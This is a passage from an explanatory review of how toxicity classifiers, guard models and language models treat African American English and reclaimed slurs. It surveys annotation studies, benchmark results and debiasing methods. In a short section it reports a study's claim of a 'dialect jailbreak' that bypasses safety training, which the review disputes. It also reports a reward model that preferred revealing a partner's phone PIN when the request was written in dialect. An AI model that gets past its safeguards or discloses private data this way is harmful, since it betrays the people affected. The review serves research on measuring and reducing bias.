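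When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that shared one of these two words, most gaps shrank and some reversed. The same classifier labelled 57.8% of AAE tweets with the n-word as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of white-aligned ones. However, the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of AAE tweets with "bitch" as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

A faulty dialect measure cannot explain the gap between authors who reported their own race, because that comparison does not group them with the dialect-alignment model. The gap was smaller there, perhaps because many African Americans tweet in standard English. The model is also more reliable on tweets than on web pages. Real differences in content cannot explain why workers called the same AAE tweets offensive less often when they were told about the dialect. Annotation therefore causes some of the gap, but nobody has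 measured how much.

Measuring how often classifiers wrongly flag African American English (AAE) as toxic would require a dataset in which people who know AAE label both dialect and toxicity. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) found no such dataset and instead assumed that every tweet in an AAE sample was harmless. Every flagged tweet then counts as a false positive, which overstates the error rate if any of the tweets are abusive. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, also recommends human dialect labels over automatic ones.

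### Annotators from the community

The obvious remedy is to recruit annotators from the group that a post concerns. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) did this for eight groups in *ModelCitizens*, where three members and three non-members rated each post. Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Non-members gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ones to posts about Asian people. Annotators from the group can therefore identify both harm that outsiders miss and harmless posts that outsiders label toxic. However, the posts were mostly machine-written statements about groups, so they provide little evidence about posts in dialect.

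Members of a community also disagree with each other, as the three native AAE speakers in the study by Deas and colleagues did when they judged which texts a language model should generate. Their kappa of 0.188 is easier to interpret with the formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the share of texts on which two annotators agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each chooses each answer. If both call 70% of texts appropriate, by chance they would agree that 49% are appropriate and that 9% are not, so *pₑ* is 58%. A kappa of 0.188 then means that they agree on 66% of texts. Each pair had about 14 texts in common, so this is roughly one more agreement than chance would produce.

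The same speakers reached a kappa of 0.747 on whether a text contained AAE features. They could all recognise the dialect but disagreed on what was appropriate.

Members of a community also disagree about the slurs it has reclaimed. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Black, LGBTQ+ and female annotators about 100 posts for each of three slurs. Each person judged a slur that their own community has reclaimed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but handles more than two annotators, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The sample was small and the annotators were untrained, but they were well placed to understand the words.

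Detailed rules produce higher agreement. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of abuse among players of romance games, two experienced players followed explicit rules for telling toxicity from disagreement and reached a kappa of 0.84. High agreement does not make labels correct, though, since two annotators who both consider the suffix "-ass" rude would agree perfectly about it whether or not they were right.

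### Separate labels for profanity, target and intent

Annotators may also disagree because a single annotation question combines several. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compare two sentences from a public test set, "What is it with you fucking women?" and "That's a great fucking idea." Both contain the same profanity, but only the first attacks a target. If annotators record profanity, target and intent separately, a developer can remove attacks and keep profanity used for emphasis, or filter all profanity from a children's product without labelling it as hate.

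The annotators for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) first named the group that a text was about, then judged whether the text was toxic, and finally marked the words responsible. After three rounds of training, their agreement (alpha) was 0.66 on the group and 0.56 on toxicity. Agreement on toxicity in earlier datasets ranged from 0.46 to 0.64, so the extra questions did not make that judgement much easier, but the answers do show what it was based on. If annotators keep marking "finna" as toxic, for example, dataset builders can find and correct the mistake.

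Intent is the hardest of the three to label. Chance and colleagues found that knowing whether a slur was derogatory and whom it targeted helped predict whether annotators would report the post, but the annotators often disagreed on those questions too.

### Context and information about the author

Some messages are impossible to judge from their words alone. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult stranger grooming a 13-year-old or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. Giving annotators more context has had mixed results. Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-4o write a comment before and after each post. This reduced disagreement between group members and non-members for posts about Black and Asian people, but increased it for posts about the other six groups. Real conversations might be more informative than invented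 ones.

Information about the author has a similar limit. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would report each post if its author belonged to their community, and whether they would if the author did not. Alpha was 0.18 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, so specifying the author's community membership did little to resolve disagreement between annotators.

A classifier also needs the information its annotators use. If they label a post harmless because its author is Black, and the classifier is given only the text, it will receive identical words with opposite labels and no way to tell them apart. Giving it the author's race would mean collecting or guessing every user's race. Advice about dialect words is easier to apply because the words are in the text.

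### Keeping the disagreement

A builder can also store every annotator's answer instead of one verdict. Under a majority vote, a post that three of five people found offensive gets the same label as one that all five did. Sap and colleagues consider such votes inadequate for labelling toxicity and suggest training models to predict the spread of answers, or the answers of particular groups. A moderation system could then remove posts that nearly everyone would find abusive and send disputed ones to a person.

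Storing every annotator's answer works only if the right people are among the annotators. If four out of five annotators misread a dialect, the stored answers will show 80% agreement that a friendly post is offensive. Recording who gave each answer lets a builder look at the answers from speakers of African American English (AAE) separately, but if only one or two of them label each post, one person's opinion can decide the result. Someone must still choose whose view prevails when the system has to keep or delete a post.

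### Labelling by language models

Many builders now use language models for labelling, which is much cheaper than paying people. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations on 20 pairs of short messages expressing confrontation or frustration. Each pair had the same content in standard English and in African American English (AAE), with the AAE version made by adding features such as habitual "be". Eighteen of the models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 also rated the AAE versions angrier. Because the content was matched, differences in what people say cannot explain the gap. However, twenty constructed pairs are a small sample, and developers have since released newer models.

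The usual quality check compares a model's labels with human ones on a small sample, and it would probably miss this bias. In a sample of 300 texts, 30 of them in AAE, a gap of nine percentage points would change about three labels, and these would count as correct if the human annotators shared the bias. Before using the model to label the whole dataset, a builder can learn more by asking AAE speakers to write matched versions of a few hundred messages and comparing the model's labels for each pair.

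## Detecting offensive language in live text

A platform that moderates live posts often knows who wrote each one, who can read it and what it replies to. Most detectors receive only the text, so they score a slur the same whether it comes from a friend or a stranger.

### What a detector knows about a post

| Detector | How it decides | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Looks for listed words | The post |
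| Fine-tuned classifier | Applies patterns learned from labelled posts | Usually just the post |
| Scoring service | Runs the provider's classifier and returns a score | The post, or the start of it |
| Guard model | Compares the text with categories of harm | The post, or a conversation with a chatbot |
| Prompted language model | Follows written instructions | Whatever the builder puts in the prompt |

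Word lists and fine-tuned classifiers are cheap to run, and the builder decides when they change. The lists have the faults of any blocklist, and the classifiers learn the bias in their labels. A scoring service saves the builder the work of training a model. The best known is the Perspective API, which Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. The API scores only the first 501 characters of a text and does not account for the speaker, the target or the conversation.

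Some guard models are more adjustable than others. Llama Guard 3 applies 14 fixed hazard categories, while Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy and returns the probability that a text violates it. Guard models are often designed to check chatbot conversations, so what they flag may not match what a forum needs to catch. Stranisci and colleagues ran Llama Guard on web sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, and 68.6% of its warnings were about intellectual property or privacy.

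A prompted language model is the most flexible option. Its instructions can include the earlier messages, the community's rules and the age of the audience, so a developer can permit swearing on a gaming forum and forbid it on a homework site, though the model may not use this information well.

### The same word as attack and as harmless speech

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests whether detectors can tell such uses apart. The researchers reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and wrote 29 kinds of short English test cases. Each harmless case closely resembles a hateful one. For example, one hateful case tells a group to "shut the fuck up once and for all", and its harmless counterpart is "I wish someone could get me the fuck out of here". In another pair, "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an insult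 and "We fought hard for queer rights" expresses solidarity. Five annotators judged every case, and the researchers kept only those where at least four agreed with the intended label, which left 3,728 clear-cut cases.

They tested two classifiers, trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja.

| Kind of case | Cases | Davidson classifier | Founta classifier | Perspective | SiftNinja |
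|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity | 140 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmless profanity | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate with a slur | 144 | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

*Share of cases classified correctly, in percent.*

All four systems correctly labelled almost all harmless profanity as harmless, but did so for only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs. SiftNinja's perfect score on profanity means little, because it labelled nearly everything harmless and caught only 9.0% of the hateful cases. Yet even SiftNinja flagged most of the reclaimed slurs, which suggests that it reacted to the words themselves. Sabadin and colleagues plausibly attribute the contrast to training data that contains plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

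The average for reclaimed slurs hides large differences between words. The Davidson classifier got 17 of the 19 cases with the n-word right, but none of those with "queer" or the f-word (here a homophobic slur). Perspective got most of the cases with "bitch" right and none of the 51 with the n-word or the f-word.

### How newer models do

Newer models do much better on HateCheck overall. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four recent Chinese language models on it in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) above 95%, compared with about 69% for Perspective in 2020.

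Wang and Song give no separate score for reclaimed slurs, but their error counts allow an estimate for one model. Of the 13 harmless cases about Black people that GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged, eight were reclaimed slurs. HateCheck has 19 such cases, so the model got about 58% of them right. This is a large improvement on Perspective, though far below the model's overall accuracy. HateCheck has been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on its test cases.

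Some models make fewer errors of one kind but more of another. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck errors for three older models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Llama 3 wrongly flagged 70.7% of reclaimed slurs and missed 5.2% of hateful ones. Mistral missed 39.0% of hateful slurs, but wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs was not among its most frequent errors.

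Less obvious cases, such as reclaimed slurs, are harder to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts from an earlier study by Chance and colleagues, which members of the targeted communities had labelled. About half of the posts came from Twitter and most of the rest from DynaHate. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority label ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the majority less often than expected by chance. The guard model WildGuard flagged every post in which the majority considered the slur reclaimed. The majority label was "reclaimed" for about 59% of all the posts, so always giving that answer would have been more accurate than most of the systems were.

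The test probably caused some of this disagreement. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt did not tell the models to do so. The annotators' low agreement with each other also makes their majority vote a weak standard. WildGuard is designed to detect harmful requests to chatbots, which may explain why it did so badly. The general-purpose models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

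A second prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use and asked the models to assume that the author was a community member. This improved the combined score for missed and false detections for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation model, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. Chance and Chang note that the models' explanations largely repeated the wording of the definitions, and they doubt that definitions can replace knowledge of context. Because the prompt added both the definitions and the assumption about the author, the experiment cannot show which helped.

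There is very little comparable evidence for other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

### When the meaning depends on the writer

In 2021, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes used Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets by prominent American drag queens. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, many of the queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers attribute this to mock impoliteness, playful insults that people trade to cope with hostility from outsiders. The comparison shows that a toxicity score is a poor measure of hatred, since white nationalists can express their views in polite language. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective systematically misses such implicit hate. The comparison does not show how many harmless tweets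 Perspective would have removed.

A more controlled study, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024), varied the writer and kept the words the same. The researchers took 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, replaced the slur in each with a blank, then filled the blank with different slurs from a list of eight. Six gender-queer annotators shared the work of judging the resulting texts. They considered 15.5% of the texts harmful if the writer belonged to the group named by the slur, and 82.4% harmful if the writer did not. A detector that gives each text a single score cannot match both sets of judgements.

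That gap is partly due to the instructions, under which most kinds of harm, such as using a slur pejoratively, counted only when an outsider wrote the post. The researchers also selected tweets that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, had rated highly toxic, so the detectors' error rates do not apply to everything gender-queer people write.

Even so, the detectors did badly on these texts. When the annotators judged the texts as written by group members, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful ones, but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful, compared with 15.5% if it had flagged everything. Telling the model that the writer was a group member helped only a little. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more, raising LLaMA 2's share of correct flags from 19% to 40%, although the share of harmful texts it caught fell from 90% to 78%.

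When no information about the writer was given, the choice of slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, but no more than 5% in the annotators' judgements. The models therefore relied much more on the particular word than the annotators did. All of these models are now old, and nobody has repeated the experiment on current ones.

### Whether grammar or vocabulary raises scores for African American English

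A similar reliance on individual words may explain why detectors flag African American English (AAE) so often. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on the Davidson and Founta datasets and ran them on 50,000 tweets with AAE scores of at least 0.9. They replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning, which reduced the share labelled hateful, abusive or offensive by roughly 20% to 30%. They also searched for four types of AAE grammar, including markers of how an action unfolds over time, and found similar results for each type. They concluded that swearing mattered much more than grammar.

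Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, repeated the swearing experiment and broadly confirmed the result, but the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words. Some of the reduction may be justified, because an insult can become less offensive without its swear word.

The finding on grammar is less secure, because the tweets had no standard English versions for comparison. Törnberg's test did use matched messages, and still found a penalty for AAE in nearly every language model. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six toxicity and sentiment tools on four datasets, with statistical controls for grammar, vocabulary and meaning. Speakers who used many AAE expressions received substantially higher toxicity scores than other speakers, even when both discussed nearly the same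 subject. Avoiding profanity would therefore probably reduce the penalty for writing in AAE but not remove it.

The widely available classifier toxic-bert scored ordinary tweets in AAE as more toxic, on average, than those in standard American English. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested it on 10,000 tweets in each dialect, sorted by the dialect-alignment model. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, which Ghimire reports as 1.8 times as high. The average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high for AAE, though still only 0.046. Different people wrote the two sets of tweets, so the gap includes any real differences in what they wrote. Ghimire also reports higher false positive rates for AAE at every threshold between the extremes, but calculates them by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless.

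### Correcting the bias

The most direct correction is for annotators familiar with the dialect to relabel the training data. A classifier trained on their labels should learn a weaker link between dialect and offence, but if the annotators mark real abuse as inoffensive, the classifier will learn that mistake.

Reweighting keeps the labels but changes how much each example counts in training. A simple version gives a tweet with dialect *d* and label *y* the weight

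$$w(d,y) = \frac{p(d)\,p(y)}{p(d,y)}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of tweets that would have this dialect and label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. In the Davidson dataset, about 100 AAE tweets have a harmless label. If AAE tweets were labelled harmless as often as tweets in the dataset as a whole, there would be about 800, so each of the 100 gets a weight of about 8. After reweighting, dialect alone no longer predicts the label. But reweighting adds no new examples of harmless AAE and does not correct wrong labels.

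*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* uses adversarial training to change the classifier itself. A second network is trained to predict a text's dialect from the classifier's internal representation, and the classifier is trained to make this prediction fail. The classifier then has less information about dialect. This can prevent it from treating dialect as a sign of abuse, but may also prevent it from learning that "his ass" is harmless in AAE.

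Dialect-aware training uses the dialect of a text to interpret it. Harris and colleagues describe one such system by Halevy and others, which includes a specialised classifier trained on African American English (AAE). Such a system needs enough correctly labelled AAE, and its builder has to identify the dialect of each post, which is difficult when posts are short.

Correcting the training data seems to work better than correcting the training method. According to Harris and colleagues, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) found that debiasing the training data reduced bias against AAE more than common debiasing techniques did. The study used older classifiers and estimated dialect with the dialect-alignment model, so its result may not hold for prompted language models, which developers can adjust without retraining.

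#### Thresholds and protection from abuse

A platform can also change the threshold at which it acts, for instance by accepting a higher toxicity score in a private group of friends than in replies to a stranger. This uses information the classifier lacks and takes almost no extra work. It works less well when the platform raises the threshold for everyone who writes in a dialect. People who write in AAE also receive abuse in AAE, and Sabadin and colleagues warn that lowering a detector's sensitivity to their dialect leaves them less protected. Harris and colleagues are particularly concerned about hate speech between Black people that targets another part of someone's identity, such as their sexuality.

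Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed slurs, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change improved the balance between missed and false detections in their test, where most uses were reclaimed. On a platform where most uses are attacks, it could cause more missed detections than it prevents false ones.

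A single threshold can also protect some people much less than others. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A platform that removed posts above 0.7 would delete the English insult and leave the Hindi one. Language models can be uneven even within English. In Wang and Song's test, the model Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups. It treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. A platform that adjusts a detector therefore needs to measure both missed abuse and false alarms for each group.

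#### Human review

People can consider the conversation and the relationship between its participants, but they cannot read everything. Reviewing even 1% of the requests that Perspective received at its peak would have meant reading five million texts a day.

Having people review only the posts a model classifies with low confidence reduces their work, but it catches errors only if the model's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. In Wang and Song's test, one model's confidence was at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors, so reviewers would never have received most of them. Two other models' confidence scores indicated errors much more reliably.

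Chance and Chang instead recommend choosing posts for review by type, and having people judge those whose meaning depends on the speaker's identity. A platform could hold posts with potentially reclaimed slurs for review while automatically removing explicit threats. The reviewers need to know the dialect and the community, and users need a way to appeal, because even well-informed reviewers will disagree.

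### The end of the Perspective API

Much of the research on toxicity depends on the Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API will operate until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool.

Repeating this research was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when researchers rescored the same text with a later version, the number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models in a public benchmark changed.

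To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, so researchers have to obtain the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. The archive lets them check earlier results on those texts and compare a new detector with Perspective. It cannot score new text, so nobody will be able to use Perspective to repeat the filtering experiments of Longpre and colleagues on a new corpus, or to measure the toxicity of a new model's output as Li and colleagues did.

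None of the obvious replacements for Perspective is equivalent to it. Detoxify is open, so researchers can keep a fixed version, but its makers trained it on Jigsaw's data and warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind its "latest" label can change, as Perspective's did. Guard models such as ShieldGemma can be downloaded, but their results depend on the policy in the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions. Anyone who replaces Perspective in a continuing study should first run the new detector on texts with archived scores, because a change of detector could otherwise look like a change in how toxic people or models are.

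## Handling profanity and dialect in what a system writes

Programs that caption, translate or chat have to choose words, and each choice can keep, mask, soften or replace the way a person speaks.

### Passing on someone else's words

Companies have chosen different defaults for profanity. YouTube's automatic captions replace potentially inappropriate words with a blank in brackets unless the video's creator turns this off. Microsoft's speech recognition service masks profanity with asterisks by default, but developers can delete or show the words instead. Its translation service keeps profanity in the translation unless a developer chooses another setting. For years the iPhone keyboard changed a common swear word to "ducking". In 2023, Apple announced that the keyboard would learn the word from people who typed it.

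Fidelity matters most in captions. If the soundtrack is uncensored but the captions blank out a word, a deaf viewer learns less than a hearing viewer and cannot tell a slur from a mild oath. In the transcript of a workplace complaint or the translation of a threat, the exact wording may be the main evidence. Under all four sets of rules for human translators that Nishimwe and colleagues compared, translators also carry swear words over into the other language.

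Masking protects the audience, for instance when captions appear on a classroom screen. It also protects speakers from speech recognition errors, since wrongly attributing a swear word to a teacher does more harm than missing one. But a program can store the exact words and mask them only on the screen, which lets each viewer choose whether to see them. A mask based on a word list still has the usual faults of a blocklist, and would blank out part of the harmless AAE sentence "I saw his ass yesterday".

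A keyboard is different because the user is the author. It can reasonably avoid suggesting a swear word that the user hasn't started to type, but changing one that the user has typed in full overrides a deliberate choice. So does changing "finna" to "final".

Dialect grammar doesn't harm readers, so the only good reason to standardise it in a transcript is to help those who don't know the dialect. But changing "He be working nights" to "He is working nights" loses the meaning that he does so regularly, which could matter in a witness statement. Speech recognition also makes more mistakes with Black speakers. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020) tested five commercial systems and found an average of 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Those systems are now old, but a transcript of African American English still needs checking against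 the recording before anyone relies on its wording.

### Models that drift towards standard English

A language model that continues or edits a text can replace its dialect without being asked. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) measured this tendency by splitting AAE tweets and their standard English versions into beginnings and endings. Given a beginning, each of six models chose the better of two endings, one in each dialect. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

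The table gives results for 2,000 test pairs, before and after two attempts to correct the tendency.

| Model | AAE ending chosen after AAE beginning | After further training | After steering | Standard ending chosen after standard beginning | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% | 79.7% | 78.2% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
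| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Before any correction, every model chose the standard ending more than half the time, even when the tweet had begun in AAE. The researchers also measured the preference directly from the probabilities that a model gives the two endings:

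$$b = \log P(\text{AAE ending} \mid \text{AAE beginning}) - \log P(\text{standard ending} \mid \text{AAE beginning})$$

If the AAE ending has a probability of one in a million and the standard one has one in 100,000, *b* is about −2.3, and the negative value indicates a preference for standard English. A score combining this measure with its counterpart for standard beginnings showed the strongest preference for standard English for tweets with a double negative such as "ain't nobody".

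Despite the study's title, no model corrected a user's text in these tests. The tests show which ending a model favours, and the model may behave differently when someone asks it to fix the punctuation in an email. The probabilities also exaggerate the effect of dialect, because a Gemini model wrote the standard versions, while people typed the AAE tweets, with the irregularities of casual writing. The Gemini text may be easier for other language models to predict for that reason alone. The results also depend on the set-up. Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63.4% of the time in the study's main audit but 42.9% of the time on the test pairs, although both sets came from the same collection.

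The proposed repair is activation steering, which Li and colleagues used to suppress toxicity, but with a direction for dialect:

1. The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of beginnings through a model and averaged the difference between its activations for AAE and for standard English. This gave a "dialect direction" for each layer of the model.
2. To find the layers that mattered, they disrupted the model's input at the AAE words, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They kept the four layers where restoration did most to bring back a preference for the AAE ending.
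3. As the model runs, a program adds the dialect direction to the activations *h* of each chosen layer *l*:

$$h'_l = h_l + \beta\, w_l\, v_l$$

Here *v* is the dialect direction, *w* gives more weight to the layers that mattered most, and β sets the overall strength.

Steering made the models choose AAE endings 18 to 24 percentage points more often, a larger increase than further training on matching examples produced. It hardly affected their choice when the beginning was in standard English, so the steered models did not switch to AAE for everyone. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5 points. The main side effect was a 19.4% rise in Phi-3's perplexity on standard English; the rise was less than 5% for the other models.

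Three native AAE speakers also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE beginnings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 9.8%. They found exaggerated AAE in 5.1% of the steered continuations and 35.2% of the unsteered ones. The speakers belonged to the research team, so an outside panel should repeat the test. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which developers who rent a commercial model do not have. They could use prompts instead, but these worked less well.

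### Judging people by their dialect

A model can also make inferences about the person who wrote a message. The best-known evidence is in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The paper adapts the matched-guise test, in which linguists play recordings in different dialects and ask listeners what each speaker is like. The adapted test gives a language model a tweet in AAE or standard English and measures the probability the model assigns to different adjectives as descriptions of the person who said it. In some tests the two tweets had the same meaning, while in others they also differed in content, as real tweets do.

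The models associated AAE with more negative adjectives, although the prompts never mentioned race. When asked directly about Black people, they gave mostly favourable answers. Sujata Gupta's *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* contrasts "brilliant" and "ambitious" for Black people with "suspicious" and "ignorant" for AAE speakers. Hofmann and colleagues call this hidden bias against AAE speakers covert racism. In hypothetical decisions, the models were also more likely to give AAE speakers less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. Training with human feedback had made the open stereotypes more positive but did not remove the covert ones.

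Newer models have the same problem. Törnberg's test of 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, also used 15 short personal introductions, each written in both AAE and standard English. All 19 models were less likely to call the AAE version professional (by 77 percentage points on average) and its writer educated (by 69 points). Sixteen models also judged the same person less intelligent when the introduction was in AAE. The rarity of AAE in formal writing might explain the lower ratings for professionalism, but it does not justify rating the writer as less intelligent.

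The models also rated the writers of the AAE introductions 31 points less hireable on average. Yet in a separate test with otherwise identical biographies, all 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected bias linked to names, which auditors often check, and overlooked dialect. A company that tests its hiring software only by changing the names on applications could therefore conclude that the software slightly favours Black applicants, and miss that it marks down applicants who write in AAE.

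#### Comparing two people side by side

Hiring software often has to rank people. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether this makes the bias worse. Three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, first separately and then with both versions in the same prompt. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's *d*:

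$$d = \frac{\text{average difference within pairs}}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}}$$

If the standard version scores half a point higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of one point, *d* is 0.5, conventionally a medium effect. When the models rated the versions separately, *d* for how articulate the tweets seemed was between about 0.6 and 0.7 in all three. Side-by-side comparison increased most gaps, and DeepSeek-V3's values rose by 52% on average, but the effect was weaker in other Llama models tested.

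Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in increased the gaps for two of the three models in side-by-side comparisons, but reduced them for two when the models rated tweets separately. Training a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores narrowed the gap for about half of the traits, but the paper gives conflicting lists of which ones, so this result is weak evidence for the method. Until there is a better remedy, a builder can at least have the model assess applicants one at a time.

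The tweet pairs are the ones Hofmann and colleagues used, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Crowdworkers wrote the standard versions and may have toned down some of the originals, which would account for part of the difference in rudeness. Törnberg's texts avoid this problem but are few and artificial.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that the prejudice extends beyond AAE to some German dialects, which models associated with more negative traits than standard German.

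#### Stating an identity and writing in a dialect

Many chatbots store facts about their users, so a model's input may include a person's race as well as their dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the two in *Dialect vs Demographics*, published in April. They asked two models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some conditions, the user stated an identity in standard English, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others, the instruction was in AAE or Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English), and the user stated no identity.

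One model, Qwen 3, never refused. The other, Gemma 3, failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times. Only 38 of these were outright refusals, while the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. The evasions were distributed as follows:

| Instruction | Evasions |
|---|---|
| Standard English, user says he is Black | 630 |
| Standard English, user says he is white or Singaporean | 848 in total for the two conditions |
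| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| AAE, no stated identity | 116 |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 |

Haq and Saldías describe the low evasion counts for AAE and Singlish as a "dialect jailbreak" that bypasses a model's safety training. The counts do not support this for AAE, which led to slightly more evasions than standard English with no stated identity. Only Singlish led to fewer. Stating any identity made Gemma much more evasive, especially if the user was Black. The experiment provides little evidence about whether dialect would help someone obtain dangerous material, because the model mostly asked for more information and the topics were sensitive but harmless.

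The study also reports that answers to dialect instructions were more negative in tone, but the difference between AAE and standard English was only 0.006 on a scale from −1 to 1. The study used a single artificial instruction for each dialect, so another wording might give different results. The large effect of a stated identity is still a good reason to check what a chatbot's memory feature adds to its prompts.

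### How reward models can favour standard English

Some of the preference for standard English may come from the last stage of training. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers in African American English (AAE), the chatbot will learn to avoid it.

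Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They also converted the prompts and answers into AAE with two rule-based programs, one for grammar and one for pronunciation spellings. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAE. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

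Some of the errors affect safety. Given "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model preferred a refusal, but given "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred an answer that supplied "1234". Another model correctly preferred advice to see a doctor about blood test results when the answers were in standard English, but preferred an offer to interpret the results when the answers were in AAE.

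The reward models also gave higher scores to standard answers than to the same answers in AAE. The gap was nearly as large after AAE prompts (average effect size 0.57) as after standard ones (0.62). A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to answer AAE prompts in standard English.

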